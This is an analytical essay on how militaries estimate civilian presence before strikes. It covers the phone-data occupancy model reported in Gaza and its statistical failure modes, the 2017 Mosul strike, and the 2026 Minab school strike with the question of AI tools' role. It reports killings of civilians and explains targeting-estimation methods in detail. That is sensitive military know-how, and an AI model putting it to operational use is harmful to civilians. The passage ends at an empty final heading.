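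The investigation reports one comparison between an estimate and its outcome, for a school that the army had recently bombed. The strike reportedly killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated were there. If the report is right, the true number present was at least that high. +972 Magazine does not name the school or give the figures, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

The article also describes a strike on a house in Khan Younis that is easier to verify but harder to connect to the model. It killed nine of the ten children of the doctor Alaa al-Najjar, and her husband died of his wounds days later. In a press release, the army called its targets "suspects" and described Khan Younis as evacuated. The statement suggests that the army considered the area empty, but it does not include the number, if any, that the software had assigned to the house. Muhammad Shehada, a political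 analyst from Gaza, told the magazine that no neighbourhood there was fully evacuated, because old people, disabled people, pregnant women and orphans often could not leave.

An earlier +972 Magazine investigation, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), reported that automated software had miscalculated the number of non-combatants in each household. The article is best known for its account of the Lavender system, which was used to identify targets rather than to count bystanders.

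+972 Magazine's sources attribute the scale of the killing to deliberate policies on how many civilians a strike could kill, and to strikes carried out without confirmation that the target was at home. The magazine does not mainly blame bad estimates. If the sources are right, a more accurate count would have sent more decisions to senior officers but would not necessarily have stopped the strikes. The sources could see only part of the system, and the IDF had not replied when the article appeared.

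### The Israeli military's replies

In reply to the New York Times investigation, the IDF (2024) said that four features set this war apart from others: the threat Hamas posed after 7 October, the urgency of repelling thousands of fighters, Hamas's presence throughout civilian infrastructure, and the tunnel network. It said these features affected "the ability to take feasible precautions in strikes". The IDF did not mention phone data in its reply, but it maintained that its methods, including its use of digital technologies, complied with the law.

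In a longer statement in January 2025, the IDF (2025) addressed the model directly. It described the criticism as concerning "occasional reliance on the general evacuation rate of a certain neighborhood" and called the resulting picture "partial and flawed", but did not deny the practice. It said that the military uses whatever information is reasonably available and that its methods of assessing harm "have had high accuracy rates". It added that nobody can expect a fail-safe assessment during intense fighting.

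In its statement, the IDF also says it takes further precautions, such as visual surveillance of the target and careful timing, when availability and circumstances allow. It argues that all methods have limits, and that intelligence about a specific building may also be partial, wrong or out of date. The New York Times had written that officers often lacked the time or resources to use better measures. The IDF agreed that this was true of "certain phases of the conflict", when such measures were unfeasible, but denied that it broke the law. It carried out tens of thousands of targeting missions and considers it unrealistic to judge them as if each were a single strike in laboratory conditions.

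The IDF denies having given sweeping authority to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. It says its thresholds determine which level of command must approve an attack, and that the commander must still judge whether the attack is proportionate, whatever the threshold. It also denies ever authorising an attack solely to kill a single Hamas commander when it expected to endanger more than 100 people. It acknowledges attacking senior figures who were with other militants at important military sites, despite the possibility of multiple casualties.

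The IDF told the Guardian that it assesses collateral damage for each target with "a variety of assessment methods and intelligence gathering measures". In its paper on data technologies, last updated in October 2026, it wrote that the assessment must consider all reasonably available information and that strikes may not be approved by category. It also told the Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage.

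Several of these statements describe what should have happened under the rules. The IDF also makes a factual claim about accuracy, but it gives no rate, no definition of an accurate estimate and no number of strikes examined. "Occasional" is equally hard to assess without knowing how many strikes relied on the neighbourhood share alone. The IDF cites investigations of alleged misconduct as a way to correct flaws, but these start from complaints, so they cannot show how often ordinary estimates were right.

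*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary by Noah Sylvia for the British defence think tank RUSI, sees no reason to doubt the accuracy of the IDF's collateral estimates, given the sophistication of Israeli intelligence. Sylvia adds that nobody can fully check the reported claims without access to the systems. The commentary predates the IDF's statement about evacuation rates. Good intelligence improves an estimate only if an officer consults it, and according to the anonymous accounts, officers often did not.

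### The dispute over statistical proportionality

Just Security calls the practice "statistical proportionality", in which a commander weighs military advantage against a number of civilians inferred from a neighbourhood average. It argues that the IDF's use of the method broke the duty to take feasible precautions because officers did not gather information they could have gathered before the strikes, and the military did not check afterwards whether the estimates were accurate.

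For the first charge, the analysis relies partly on Israel's own legal history. In its ruling on targeted killings, the Israeli Supreme Court required "information which has been most thoroughly verified". A government commission that examined the 2002 assassination of the Hamas leader Salah Shehade, which also killed 14 bystanders, stressed the need for positive intelligence on civilians near the target. It concluded that the attack might not have gone ahead if the military had put proper resources into examining the expected harm.

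Just Security then argues that the IDF could have checked the buildings, because Gaza is about 25 miles long and at most 7.5 miles wide, dozens of drones watch its cities, and the IDF can put any building under surveillance within minutes. A rough calculation partly supports this. Israel fired about 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks, or about 600 a day. Even if each had been a separate strike, watching each building for an hour with its own drone would have taken about 26 drones flying around the clock. But the same drones also had to support troops and look for rocket crews, and an hour of watching would miss people who stayed indoors.

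The soldier who spoke to the Washington Post believed that without the software, the military might have called residents to check whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate. The control room in Beersheba had phone numbers for tens of thousands of civilians, and the IDF reports that it made many individual warning calls. Calling will not always work, since the network may be down or the call may alert the target.

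That last problem matters legally. The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*, a defence of the IDF by retired US commanders whom the IDF had briefed, emphasises that the law requires only feasible precautions. A force need not take a measure if it is unable to, or if doing so would sacrifice the military advantage. The article does not discuss the phone model, but its reasoning would apply to a planner with an hour to act and no drone available.

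Just Security expects the IDF to argue that nothing more precise was feasible in the early days of the war, that a statistical estimate was better than none, and that Hamas's use of human shields made precautions harder. It grants that these arguments may hold in some cases, "perhaps even in many". But in its view, the law does not allow a general authorisation to strike without considering intelligence that officers could reasonably have obtained. Just Security also notes that the IDF had not explicitly addressed the legal issues, but the January 2025 statement does so, largely on the grounds Just Security expected.

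The reply about feasibility is strongest for October 2023 and weakens over time. The strikes that +972 Magazine's sources described took place in May 2025, about nineteen months into the war. By then, the sources said, most targets were low-level operatives, and some had no rank. A low-ranking militant at home is seldom so urgent a target that there is no time to check the house. Because striking him brings little military advantage, the number of civilians matters more to the legal judgment. Marta Bo, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told the magazine that using imprecise statistical data to determine civilian harm could violate the principle of precaution.

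Whether a statistical estimate is better than none depends on what planners would have used without it. Without phone data, they would still have had the prewar number of residents, which would have put ten people in the house instead of five or two. Using that number would have blocked lawful strikes or sent them to senior officers unnecessarily in areas that really had emptied, but it would have been safer where people had stayed. In the evacuated north, the phone model therefore replaced a cautious default with a lower figure, and the benefit to civilians depended on that figure being right. In the crowded south, where the share could exceed one, the model would have raised the estimate and protected people better than the old records.

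Just Security cites the German tank problem of the Second World War as a success for statistics. Allied mathematicians used the serial numbers of captured and damaged tanks to estimate German output at 246 a month. Intelligence reports had put it at 1,400, and German records later showed 245. The Gaza model lacked two advantages of that estimate. The serial numbers came from the tanks themselves, while a phone is only a proxy for a person. The mathematicians also wanted a national total, in which local errors tend to even out, whereas a strike planner needs the number of people in one building.

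The second charge, about checking accuracy afterwards, has a weaker basis in treaty law. Just Security concedes that no treaty clearly requires reviews after an attack. It derives a duty to conduct them from the obligation to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which appears in Additional Protocol I but not in the Israeli or American definitions of precautions. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards that obligation as customary law, binding on both countries. The political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, endorsed by 88 states, encourages armed forces to record civilian casualties but is not binding.

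The second charge is harder to answer in practice than the first. Reviewing a strike afterward does not delay it, so the pressure of battle explains little. Media reports cited by Just Security describe repeated warnings about the method from inside the IDF and from American officers, and counts of the civilians killed were rare. The IDF objects that the law judges commanders on what they knew beforehand. That is a reasonable defense for an officer who relied on the model in its first weeks, but it is less persuasive for later strikes, because by then the military could have collected the results of earlier ones.

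Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of "thousands of legally defensible decisions". +972 Magazine's intelligence sources believe that low estimates let the army approve more strikes while claiming they were proportionate. Intent is difficult to establish from anonymous testimony, but an officer who receives an estimate of two people for a house of ten has little reason to look further, whether or not anyone designed the system to undercount.

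## Why estimates fail when people flee, gather and lose phone service

An estimate that two people are in a house that used to hold ten can be wrong for three reasons. The list of prewar residents may be inaccurate, the phone count may give the wrong number of people who stayed in the neighbourhood, and the share of people who left the house may differ from the share who left the neighbourhood. These errors multiply, so moderate errors can combine into a very large one.

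The method that soldiers and journalists described in Gaza comes down to one line:

estimate = recorded residents × (phones now ÷ phones before)

In an invented sector of 200 buildings, the records list 10 residents per building, or 2,000 in all. Before the war, the towers picked up 1,000 active phones there. Now they pick up 250, a quarter as many, so the model assigns 2.5 people to every building. At 25 per cent, all 200 buildings would also show green on the display that a soldier described to the Washington Post.

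### Three errors that multiply

The number of people really in a building is its true number of prewar residents multiplied by the building's own share remaining. That share can exceed one, because a house may take in more people than it has lost. Dividing by the estimate gives:

true number ÷ estimate = (true prewar residents × building's share remaining) ÷ (recorded residents × share of phones remaining)

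Now multiply and divide the right-hand side by the share of the sector's people who remain. The value does not change, but the terms fall into three ratios:

true number ÷ estimate = (true ÷ recorded prewar residents) × (sector's share of people remaining ÷ its share of phones remaining) × (building's share of people remaining ÷ sector's share of people remaining)

These are the record ratio, the phone ratio and the gathering ratio. A ratio of 1 contributes no error, and a ratio above 1 makes the estimate too low. The equation is only a rearrangement, so it holds whatever people do. The method is accurate for a given building only if all three ratios are near 1 or they happen to cancel.

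The rows below differ only in the actual conditions. In each row, the towers pick up 250 phones and the model assigns 2.5 people to each building.

| What happened in the sector | People in each occupied building | Record ratio | Phone ratio | Gathering ratio | True number ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every building kept a quarter of its residents | 2.5 on average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter of the households stayed, whole | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
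| 500 people stayed and gathered in 25 buildings | 20 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| The same, but half the phones present are dead, so 1,000 people stayed | 40 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| The same, but each building really had 12 prewar residents | 48 | 1.2 | 2 | 8 | 19.2 |

When 500 people gather in 25 of a sector's 200 buildings, the model still gets the sector total right, but it spreads them evenly and estimates two or three people per building. The 25 occupied buildings hold 20 people each, eight times the estimate, and the other 175 are empty. If half the phones are also dead, the model counts 500 people when 1,000 are there, and each occupied building holds 40 people, 16 times the estimate. A planner who expected a strike to kill everyone inside one of these buildings would forecast two or three deaths instead of 40. That forecast is below the limit of 20 that reporters described in Israel, so a mid-ranking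 officer could have approved the strike.

### Old records and silent phones

Births raise the record ratio, and deaths and emigration before the war lower it. Suppose the records come from a ten-year-old census, as the figures on the Israeli military's website seem to. If a quarter of a building's residents were born after the census and nobody else came or went, the records list three people for every four who live there, a ratio of 1.33. The ratio would be higher if an extra storey had been built for a married son, and lower if a family had moved across town. Outdated records probably cause the smallest of the three errors in most houses, since few households double in size in a decade.

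The phone ratio rises when phones disconnect from the network while their owners stay. The National (2024) reported in January that a man in Gaza's Nuseirat camp was charging his neighbours' phones from two solar panels on his car. A child paid him one shekel, about 27 US cents, to charge her mother's phone to 50 per cent. Families who pay for charging have good reason to keep their phones switched off.

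Even charged phones drop out of the count when the network fails. By July 2024 very few of Gaza's towers were working, according to *ETC Palestine SitRep 35* (2024), a bulletin from the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster, the aid agencies that handle communications in emergencies. One of the two mobile operators, Ooredoo, had no service at all in Jabalia, in the north. If the two operators had equal numbers of customers there, the count of active phones would have halved without anyone leaving. In June 2025 the cluster reported that a cut cable had blacked out southern and central Gaza, the third major disruption within a week.

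Partial failures of phone service are more dangerous than total ones because they are harder to notice. If the phone count drops to zero, the model estimates that every building is empty, which an officer should recognize as absurd. A drop by half looks the same as an evacuation. An analyst who knew what share of phones were dead could correct the estimate, but the formula doesn't account for them.

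The phone ratio can also exceed 1 when every phone works. *Can Mobile Phone Data Improve Emergency Response to Natural Disasters?* notes that women, the poor, the young and the elderly are probably less likely to own a phone. Suppose that 1,000 of the sector's 2,000 people leave and take 750 of its 1,000 phones. The 1,000 who stay, many of them old people and mothers with small children, have 250 phones. The phone ratio is 2, the same as if everyone had stayed and half the phones had lost power.

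The best argument for relying on phone data is that people without phones may move much as phone owners do. *Mobile phone data reveal the effects of violence on internal displacement*, a study of Afghanistan, notes that other research has found this in some places, but that violence may displace the two groups differently. The study tracked movement between districts, which is far easier than counting the people in a house.

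The phone count can also be too high, because soldiers and aid workers bring phones into a sector. *Context-Aware Displacement Estimation from Mobile Phone Data* (Idzalika, Muztahid and Prasojo, 2026) explains that a phone may not connect to the nearest tower, because networks spread their load across towers. One broken tower could therefore make its own sector look empty, which could get people killed, and make the next one look busy, which might block a lawful strike.

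### Reading a neighbourhood's average as a house's headcount

Better phone data would bring the phone ratio closer to 1 but would not change the gathering ratio. Even if every person in the sector carried a charged phone and the software counted all of them, it would still assign the average of 2.5 people to a building that held 20. Treating a group's average as the value for each of its members is a mistake that statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

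Checking a sector's total population cannot reveal that people have crowded into some of its buildings. As long as everyone is in one of those buildings, the average gathering ratio, weighted by each building's prewar residents, always equals 1, because any crowded house is offset by emptier ones.

The estimate for a crowded house is furthest off where the sector looks emptiest. If a house holds twice its prewar number of people and 80 per cent of the sector's people remain, its gathering ratio is 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5. The ratio rises to 8 if 25 per cent remain, and to 20 if 10 per cent remain. A low share remaining also makes a strike easier to approve.

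People who arrive from elsewhere cause little error in the sector's total if their phones work, because the towers count them too. But the model spreads them over all 200 buildings in proportion to each building's recorded residents. A school has no recorded residents, so the formula gives zero however many families sleep there. The Israeli military must have had another source for schools, because the school strike that +972 Magazine's source described had an estimate above zero.

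Humanitarian analysts who use the same kind of data are more cautious about estimates for small areas. Idzalika and colleagues, who studied displacement after a typhoon in the Philippines, recommend analysing whole cities or municipalities by default. They advise caution even with results for a *barangay*, the smallest Philippine administrative district. The data give the position of the phone tower, and the user may be anywhere within its range. They also designed their method for sudden disasters with a clear starting date, and write that it would need changes for use in a conflict.

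### Why the building planners choose is not an average one

If a planner picked buildings at random, the sector average would be correct over many picks. On average, one pick in eight would be a building with 20 people and the rest would be empty, which gives the estimated 2.5 people per building. A defender of the model could therefore argue that its errors even out over a long campaign.

Planners don't choose houses at random. If they strike a house because a particular militant is at home, the house is occupied, so in the example it must be one of the 25 that hold 20 people. The estimate is then eight times too low every time. These errors don't cancel out across strikes, because planners never target the empty buildings that lower the average.

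This happens even if nobody gathers. Families usually leave or stay together. If 50 of the 200 households stay whole, the sector has lost three quarters of its people, but every occupied house still holds its usual ten. The prewar record was right for those houses, and the phone adjustment cut it to a quarter of the true number. The adjustment works for an occupied house only if each relative decides separately. Then, if the militant is one of ten residents and is at home, each of the other nine has a 25 per cent chance of being there, and the planner should expect 2.25 of them.

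There is a general formula for this selection effect. If planners pick a random person in the sector and strike the building that person is in, the average number of people inside is:

average per building + (variance ÷ average per building)

The variance measures how unevenly people are spread across the buildings. In the example it is 43.75, so the result is 2.5 + 17.5 = 20. If people were spread evenly, the variance would be zero and the sector average would be right. The average becomes less accurate as people cluster more.

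The effect is weaker when planners do not know whether the target is home, and +972 Magazine's sources said that some strikes went ahead without confirmation. Suppose the militant is home half the time and his building is otherwise average. The expected number is then 11.25, still four and a half times the estimate. The effect can also reverse, because fighters may take over an abandoned building, and their presence is then evidence that the residents have left. The planners of the 2017 strike in Mosul's al-Jadida district could reasonably have drawn that conclusion, since Islamic State had been driving families out of their homes there.

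### The house in al-Jadida

The Mosul strike is evidence about old records and people gathering, but not about phone counts, which played no part in the decision. The evidence is unusually good because an official investigation, journalists and human rights researchers all described the same house.

Accounts broadly agree on why people went to the Mosul house. Witnesses quoted in *US air strike turned a home in Mosul into a death trap*, an Associated Press report in Gulf News from before the official findings, said the owner, businessman Tayseer Abu Tawfiq, took in anyone who needed shelter. The house had a cellar and concrete floors, and a relative of some of the dead told The New Arab (*Iraqi man loses 14 relatives in deadly Mosul strike*) that people thought it was the safest place nearby. General Isler, who led the US inquiry, gave similar reasons to Air Force Times (2017), including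 walls up to 31 inches thick and a bathroom in the basement.

Abu Tawfiq's own family numbered 14. Isler estimated that 101 to 137 people were sheltering there, seven to ten times the number an accurate register of the family would have shown. A man named Khalid told the Associated Press that he left on the afternoon of 16 March, the day before the strike, because around a dozen families had moved in and more were coming. A headcount from earlier that week would also have been out of date.

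Amnesty International's *At Any Cost*, which accuses Iraqi and coalition forces of repeated unlawful attacks in west Mosul, shows that other houses were crowded too. Groups of 15 to 100 people often sheltered in a single home. One man said that 75 people were living in his house, which usually held no more than ten, and that all the houses in the neighbourhood were like that. On 20 April 2017, an explosion hit a house in the al-Thawra district with 104 people inside. Two of them died and nearly everyone else was injured, so crowding does not always lead to a death toll like al-Jadida's.

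Islamic State caused much of the crowding. As it lost ground, its fighters forced civilians into the districts it still held and shot people who tried to leave. Amnesty also found that leaflets dropped from planes before the bombardment told residents to stay at home. If fighters evict everyone from 100 of the 200 buildings in the example but let nobody leave the sector, the other 100 must hold an average of 20 people each. A planner who subtracts an evicted family from one house therefore has to add it to another.

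Observers had little chance of seeing the families. Air Force Times reported that Iraqi soldiers had blind spots on the north side of the house and that bad weather had hampered the drones on 15 and 16 March. The weather was also bad on the morning of the strike, according to WFAE's *Pentagon Reveals Results Of Probe Into Deadly Mosul Airstrike* (2017). Fighters had knocked holes through the walls between houses, and a resident told Amnesty International that civilians used such holes too. Some families hid in silence and left the taps off so that running water would not give them away.

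Under these conditions, seeing nobody is weak evidence that a building isn't crowded. Suppose one building in eight is crowded, as in the example, and watchers would miss a crowd half the time. If they watch a building and see nobody, the chance that it is crowded falls only from 12.5 per cent to about 7 per cent.

A phone model would hardly have helped. Islamic State banned mobile phones in the areas it controlled. Some people kept them anyway, and the relative who spoke to The New Arab had been in touch with his sister by phone until the day before she died in the house. But few phones would have been active relative to the number of people, so the formula would probably have estimated that only a small share of residents remained in a district packed with people.

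The dispute is about whether the house also held snipers and explosives. Residents told AP the day after the findings came out that it had held neither. Ali Zanoun, one of only two people inside to survive, had earlier said that fighters never used it. Isler relied on Iraqi observers' reports of snipers, chemical residue that did not match the American bomb, and a crater away from where the bomb entered. The physical evidence is hard to explain without other explosives. It is less clear whether snipers were there, because the observers and witnesses contradict each other and fighters could have entered through the walls without the families in the basement knowing.

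Both sides agree that the house was a poor place for a sniper. Witnesses said the families chose it for its modest height and its position off the main road. To Isler, its unsuitability for snipers suggested that fighters had used it to draw an air strike onto civilians. If he was right, the enemy was choosing which building the coalition would hit and had a reason to choose a full one. This selection effect would have made the snipers' presence a sign that civilians were inside, so planners who took it as a sign that civilians had left would have been wrong.

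Amnesty argues that a 500-pound bomb was excessive against two snipers on a building full of civilians, even if nobody could have foreseen the explosives. Isler answers that the officer did not know the building was full. So the disagreement is about whether crowding was foreseeable. Many of Amnesty's accounts of packed houses date from April and May, after the strike, which somewhat weakens the case that it was. But Zanoun's family had spent a week moving from house to house in search of shelter before they reached Abu Tawfiq's. The coalition had grounds to suspect that some houses were full, though it could not have known which.

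Other nearby houses may also have been full. Rescue teams reported more than 200 bodies from the area in the days after the strike, according to AP, though fighting had also destroyed other homes. Airwars lists the highest local claims separately because they may combine several days of violence. A declassified US file, Airwars' *CIVCAS Cell Initial Assessment* (2022), shows that the military closed its review of that larger claim because the reports gave no time of day. The military's own logs listed between four and seven strikes near the hospital that the reports mentioned.

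### Three kinds of distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers sort such failures by what has changed. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating how common each category is in a group, describes the usual three kinds. In what follows, x is the model's input, such as a building's record and the sector's phone share, and y is what the model should predict, in this case the number of people in the building.

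In covariate shift, the inputs x change but their relationship to the outcome y does not. An evacuation on its own is close to this. No sector had lost three quarters of its phones before the war, but the formula still holds if each remaining phone still represents two people and all the buildings empty evenly. A learned model may still do badly, because its training data included no sector like this one.

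In concept shift, the same x goes with a different y. For example, when half the phones are dead, 250 working phones mean 1,000 people instead of 500. Gathering is harder to detect because it can leave the average at 2.5 while changing how people are spread around it, so a model that reports only an average will not show the change. Strictly defined, concept shift requires the inputs to stay the same, but war usually changes both the inputs and their relationship to y.

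Prior probability shift happens when some outcomes become more or less common but each outcome still produces the same signs. Suppose camera software flags 90 per cent of crowded buildings and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. If one of a sector's 200 buildings is crowded, about 8 per cent of the flags are right. If 25 are crowded, about 72 per cent are right, although the software has not changed. An officer who learned to dismiss the flags in quieter times would now be dismissing mostly correct ones.

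An armed force can learn the death toll only for buildings it struck, not for those it spared because the estimate was high. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) calls this kind of problem selective labels, meaning that the outcome is known only for the cases somebody selected. The paper considers it together with covariate shift, but assumes that selection depended only on information in the data. That assumption fails if a planner acted on an informant's tip that was never entered in the database.

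### How models' confidence holds up when the data change

Some estimators learn from examples instead of applying a fixed formula. The image recognition that Israel reportedly ran on drone footage is probably one of them. Such models usually attach a confidence score to each answer, and a score that fell whenever the input was unfamiliar would be a useful warning. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that about 60 per cent of the answers it gives with 60 per cent confidence are right. According to *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), models that are well calibrated on old data are frequently miscalibrated under covariate shift, when new inputs differ from those they learned from. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) warns that the usual failure is dangerous overconfidence.

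The experiment closest to the crowded-house case is by Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories from some kinds within each, then tested them on the kinds left out. For example, a model might learn "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars, then be tested on ships. One standard model, ResNet-50, correctly classified 91 per cent of images of familiar kinds and 61 per cent of new ones, yet its average confidence fell only from 93 to 82 per cent. Across all the models and datasets, accuracy dropped by 7 to 40 percentage points and confidence by 2 to 16.

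The researchers then added blur, noise and similar faults to familiar images until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had lost on the new kinds. Its confidence fell by an average of 17 points on the damaged images, compared with 10 on clear images of the new kinds. Bad weather over Mosul is more like the image damage. A house with 40 people indoors is a clear picture with unfamiliar contents, since from above it looks like any other house.

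Adjusting the confidence scores on familiar kinds narrowed the gap but did not close it. The scores had also become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which rescaling cannot fix. If a force sent only low-confidence cases to a human analyst, more of the mistakes would go unreviewed because they had high scores.

The models tested were image classifiers, most of them trained from scratch on public photographs, and none counted people. In Su and colleagues' tests, starting from a pretrained model reduced overconfidence but did not remove it. Larger and more varied training data may help military systems too, but armed forces have not published comparable tests.

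Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found something similar with more realistic changes. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on changed data, such as images from different hospital scanners or places. Models adapted from large pretrained ones were consistently better calibrated, and averaging several models also helped. But methods that improved calibration on changed data often made it worse on familiar data. A force that chose between two versions of an estimator by testing them on peacetime records could therefore pick the one more overconfident in war.

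## Outdated records of what a building is: the school strike in Minab

The Gaza method miscounts the people in a house, but it relies on a record that correctly identifies the building as a house. Records of a building's function also go out of date, and that error affects an earlier step. A building's function determines first whether a commander may attack it, and then which population density applies. The US worksheet leaves out the occupants of wholly military targets, so if a school is listed as a barracks, its pupils are not counted in the estimate.

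Suppose a school has 20,000 square feet of floor space and 10 people per 1,000 square feet. If it stands close to a target and the casualty factor is 1.0, it adds 200 casualties to the estimate. If planners mistake it for a barracks and choose it as the target, it adds none. An analyst can correct a density that is three times too low by tripling it, but multiplying a casualty estimate of zero still gives zero.

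Something very similar seems to have happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

### A school in the images and a base in the database

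Satellite images show that the building was inside the base's perimeter in 2013. By 2016, according to Amnesty International (2026), walls separated it from the base and it had its own three gated entrances. By 2018 its grounds and walls were painted like those of other schools in the area. The New York Times (2026) found that nearby watchtowers had disappeared and that a sports field had appeared on the asphalt. The school had also been on the internet for years, as Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents.

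At least one American analyst apparently noticed that the building had become a school. A US official quoted in the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) said that someone had identified it as a school as early as seven years ago, but that word did not spread enough among the staffs and agencies involved. CNN reported in July on what may be the same discovery. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026) summarises CNN as reporting that an analyst noted the changes in a digital tool that was not connected to the official targeting database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), based on the same CNN story, says a surveillance tool picked up the changes, so it is unclear whether a person or a program saw them first. Newser relays a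 different version from the news site Semafor, in which analysts missed subtle changes in the images or never entered the school in the databases. These accounts could all be true of different analysts.

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and relies on people entering changes by hand. The Pentagon was replacing it with an AI-backed system called MARS, but the replacement was years behind schedule. People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, had passed on a code labelling the school as a military target. Officers at US Central Command then used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike.

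### The alerts

CNN's three sources said that the target database flagged intelligence that was years old and needed re-checking, and that a target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. According to Harici, commanders approved targets with flagged intelligence anyway to "speed things up", and two of the three sources said that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

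Analysts had thousands of records to update before the war and could not finish. They began with moving targets and places that threatened US forces. Fixed sites were a lower priority, and the record for the Guard facility beside the school was more than ten years old.

Central Command should have had another chance to catch the error. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against newer satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The New York Times also reports that officers sometimes skip this check in the first days of a war. Wes Bryant, who called in thousands of air strikes and later advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on outdated imagery was common.

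The Joint Chiefs' 2015 limit of 90 days on the age of images would not necessarily have helped, even though a satellite image from December 2025, less than 90 days before the strike, shows dozens of children in the schoolyard. The limit applies to images that analysts use to find civilians near a target. If someone has already identified the target as military, an analyst can study a recent image of its surroundings without checking again what the target is.

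### The strike and the dead

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When news came of bombs falling on Tehran, staff phoned parents and asked them to collect their children. Many had not arrived when the missiles hit. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), but a teacher who survived remembered the first missile hitting at about 11:16. Airwars (2026), which collected her account, records at least two missiles. Iran's education ministry counted three. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there.

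The published tolls differ by up to 26 deaths. Part of the confusion is over who the number 168 includes. The Associated Press gives it as state media's total for everyone killed, while CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives state media's figure as 168 children plus 14 adults.

| Source of the toll | Dead | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
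| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils, 26 teachers, 7 parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 157 people identified by name, 123 of them children |
| Iranian state media, in the Associated Press | 168 | everyone, mostly children |
| Iranian officials, in The New York Times | at least 175 | everyone, mostly children |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |

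The lower figures are probably closer to the truth. Doctors could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies, and a count made from remains can easily include one person twice. After DNA tests, the prosecutor reduced the official toll from 168 to 156, even though 168 had become a national symbol and Iran's negotiators had named their team "Minab 168". A government inflating the toll would have had little reason to lower it. Airwars reached almost the same number as the prosecutor's revised figure by tracing names and family ties through dozens of sources.

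Amnesty International also gives a death toll of 156. A UN fact-finding mission reports at least 178 deaths in two US strikes, including 22 in the town of Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 for Minab. If these two figures draw on the prosecutor's list, they add less support than they seem to.

Nobody has published how many civilians planners expected to kill. Estimates of the number of pupils inside range from 170 to 264, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike. It notes that an officer who sincerely believed the building was an unoccupied military facility could have judged the risk to civilians minimal.

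### What the public evidence supports

Images and open sources establish that the building was converted into a school, looked like one and was damaged. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the adjacent compound were the only places struck within 5 kilometres over three days, which makes a stray missile unlikely. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, and the United States is the only party to the war that uses Tomahawks. President Trump first blamed Iran and said as late as June, "I don't think it was us."

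The whole account of how the record reached the strike list, including the Defense Intelligence Agency's label, the analyst's discovery and the alerts, comes from anonymous sources. The label is fairly secure because several outlets with different sources agree on it. The report of the alerts comes only from CNN, though other outlets have repeated it.

Bryant told the Associated Press on the record that people at the Pentagon knew another safeguard, the no-strike list, was out of date when he worked there. He said cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stopped the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from updating it. CNN's sources said that Central Command's own team of civilian casualty specialists shrank from ten people to one. The cuts may explain why nobody caught the error in 2026, but they cannot explain why the target record was already wrong years earlier or why the analyst's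 discovery did not lead to a correction. It is not public whether the school was ever on the no-strike list.

### Whether AI was to blame

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered AI models and other data software as possible causes, but that new technology was unlikely to be responsible. They described an ordinary human error. The software included the Maven Smart System, which works with Claude, Anthropic's language model, to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The newspaper added that Claude does not directly create targets.

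Reports in September attributed a larger role to AI. Bloomberg described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry, and *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises the inquiry's findings as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, adds staff cuts and old imagery. Its headline names only AI, but its text lists overreliance on AI as one of several contributing factors.

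These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. Software almost certainly did not create the error, because the label dated from when the building was part of a base. If CNN's sources are right, the databases gave correct warnings and senior officers set them aside. AI may still have contributed if it produced targets faster than people could check them, or if officers trusted an entry more because it appeared in a modern system. Just Security raises the second possibility only as a question for investigators, asking whether a tool like Maven gave an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence".

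The public evidence is not enough to determine how much the reliance on AI mattered. Investigators would need to know whether the age alerts appeared in the planners' software, and whether anyone skipped checking recent images because the software had presented the target as ready. Software that compares old and new images, as CNA has proposed, might also have prevented the strike, since it should detect changes such as a painted playground.

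### The inquiries since

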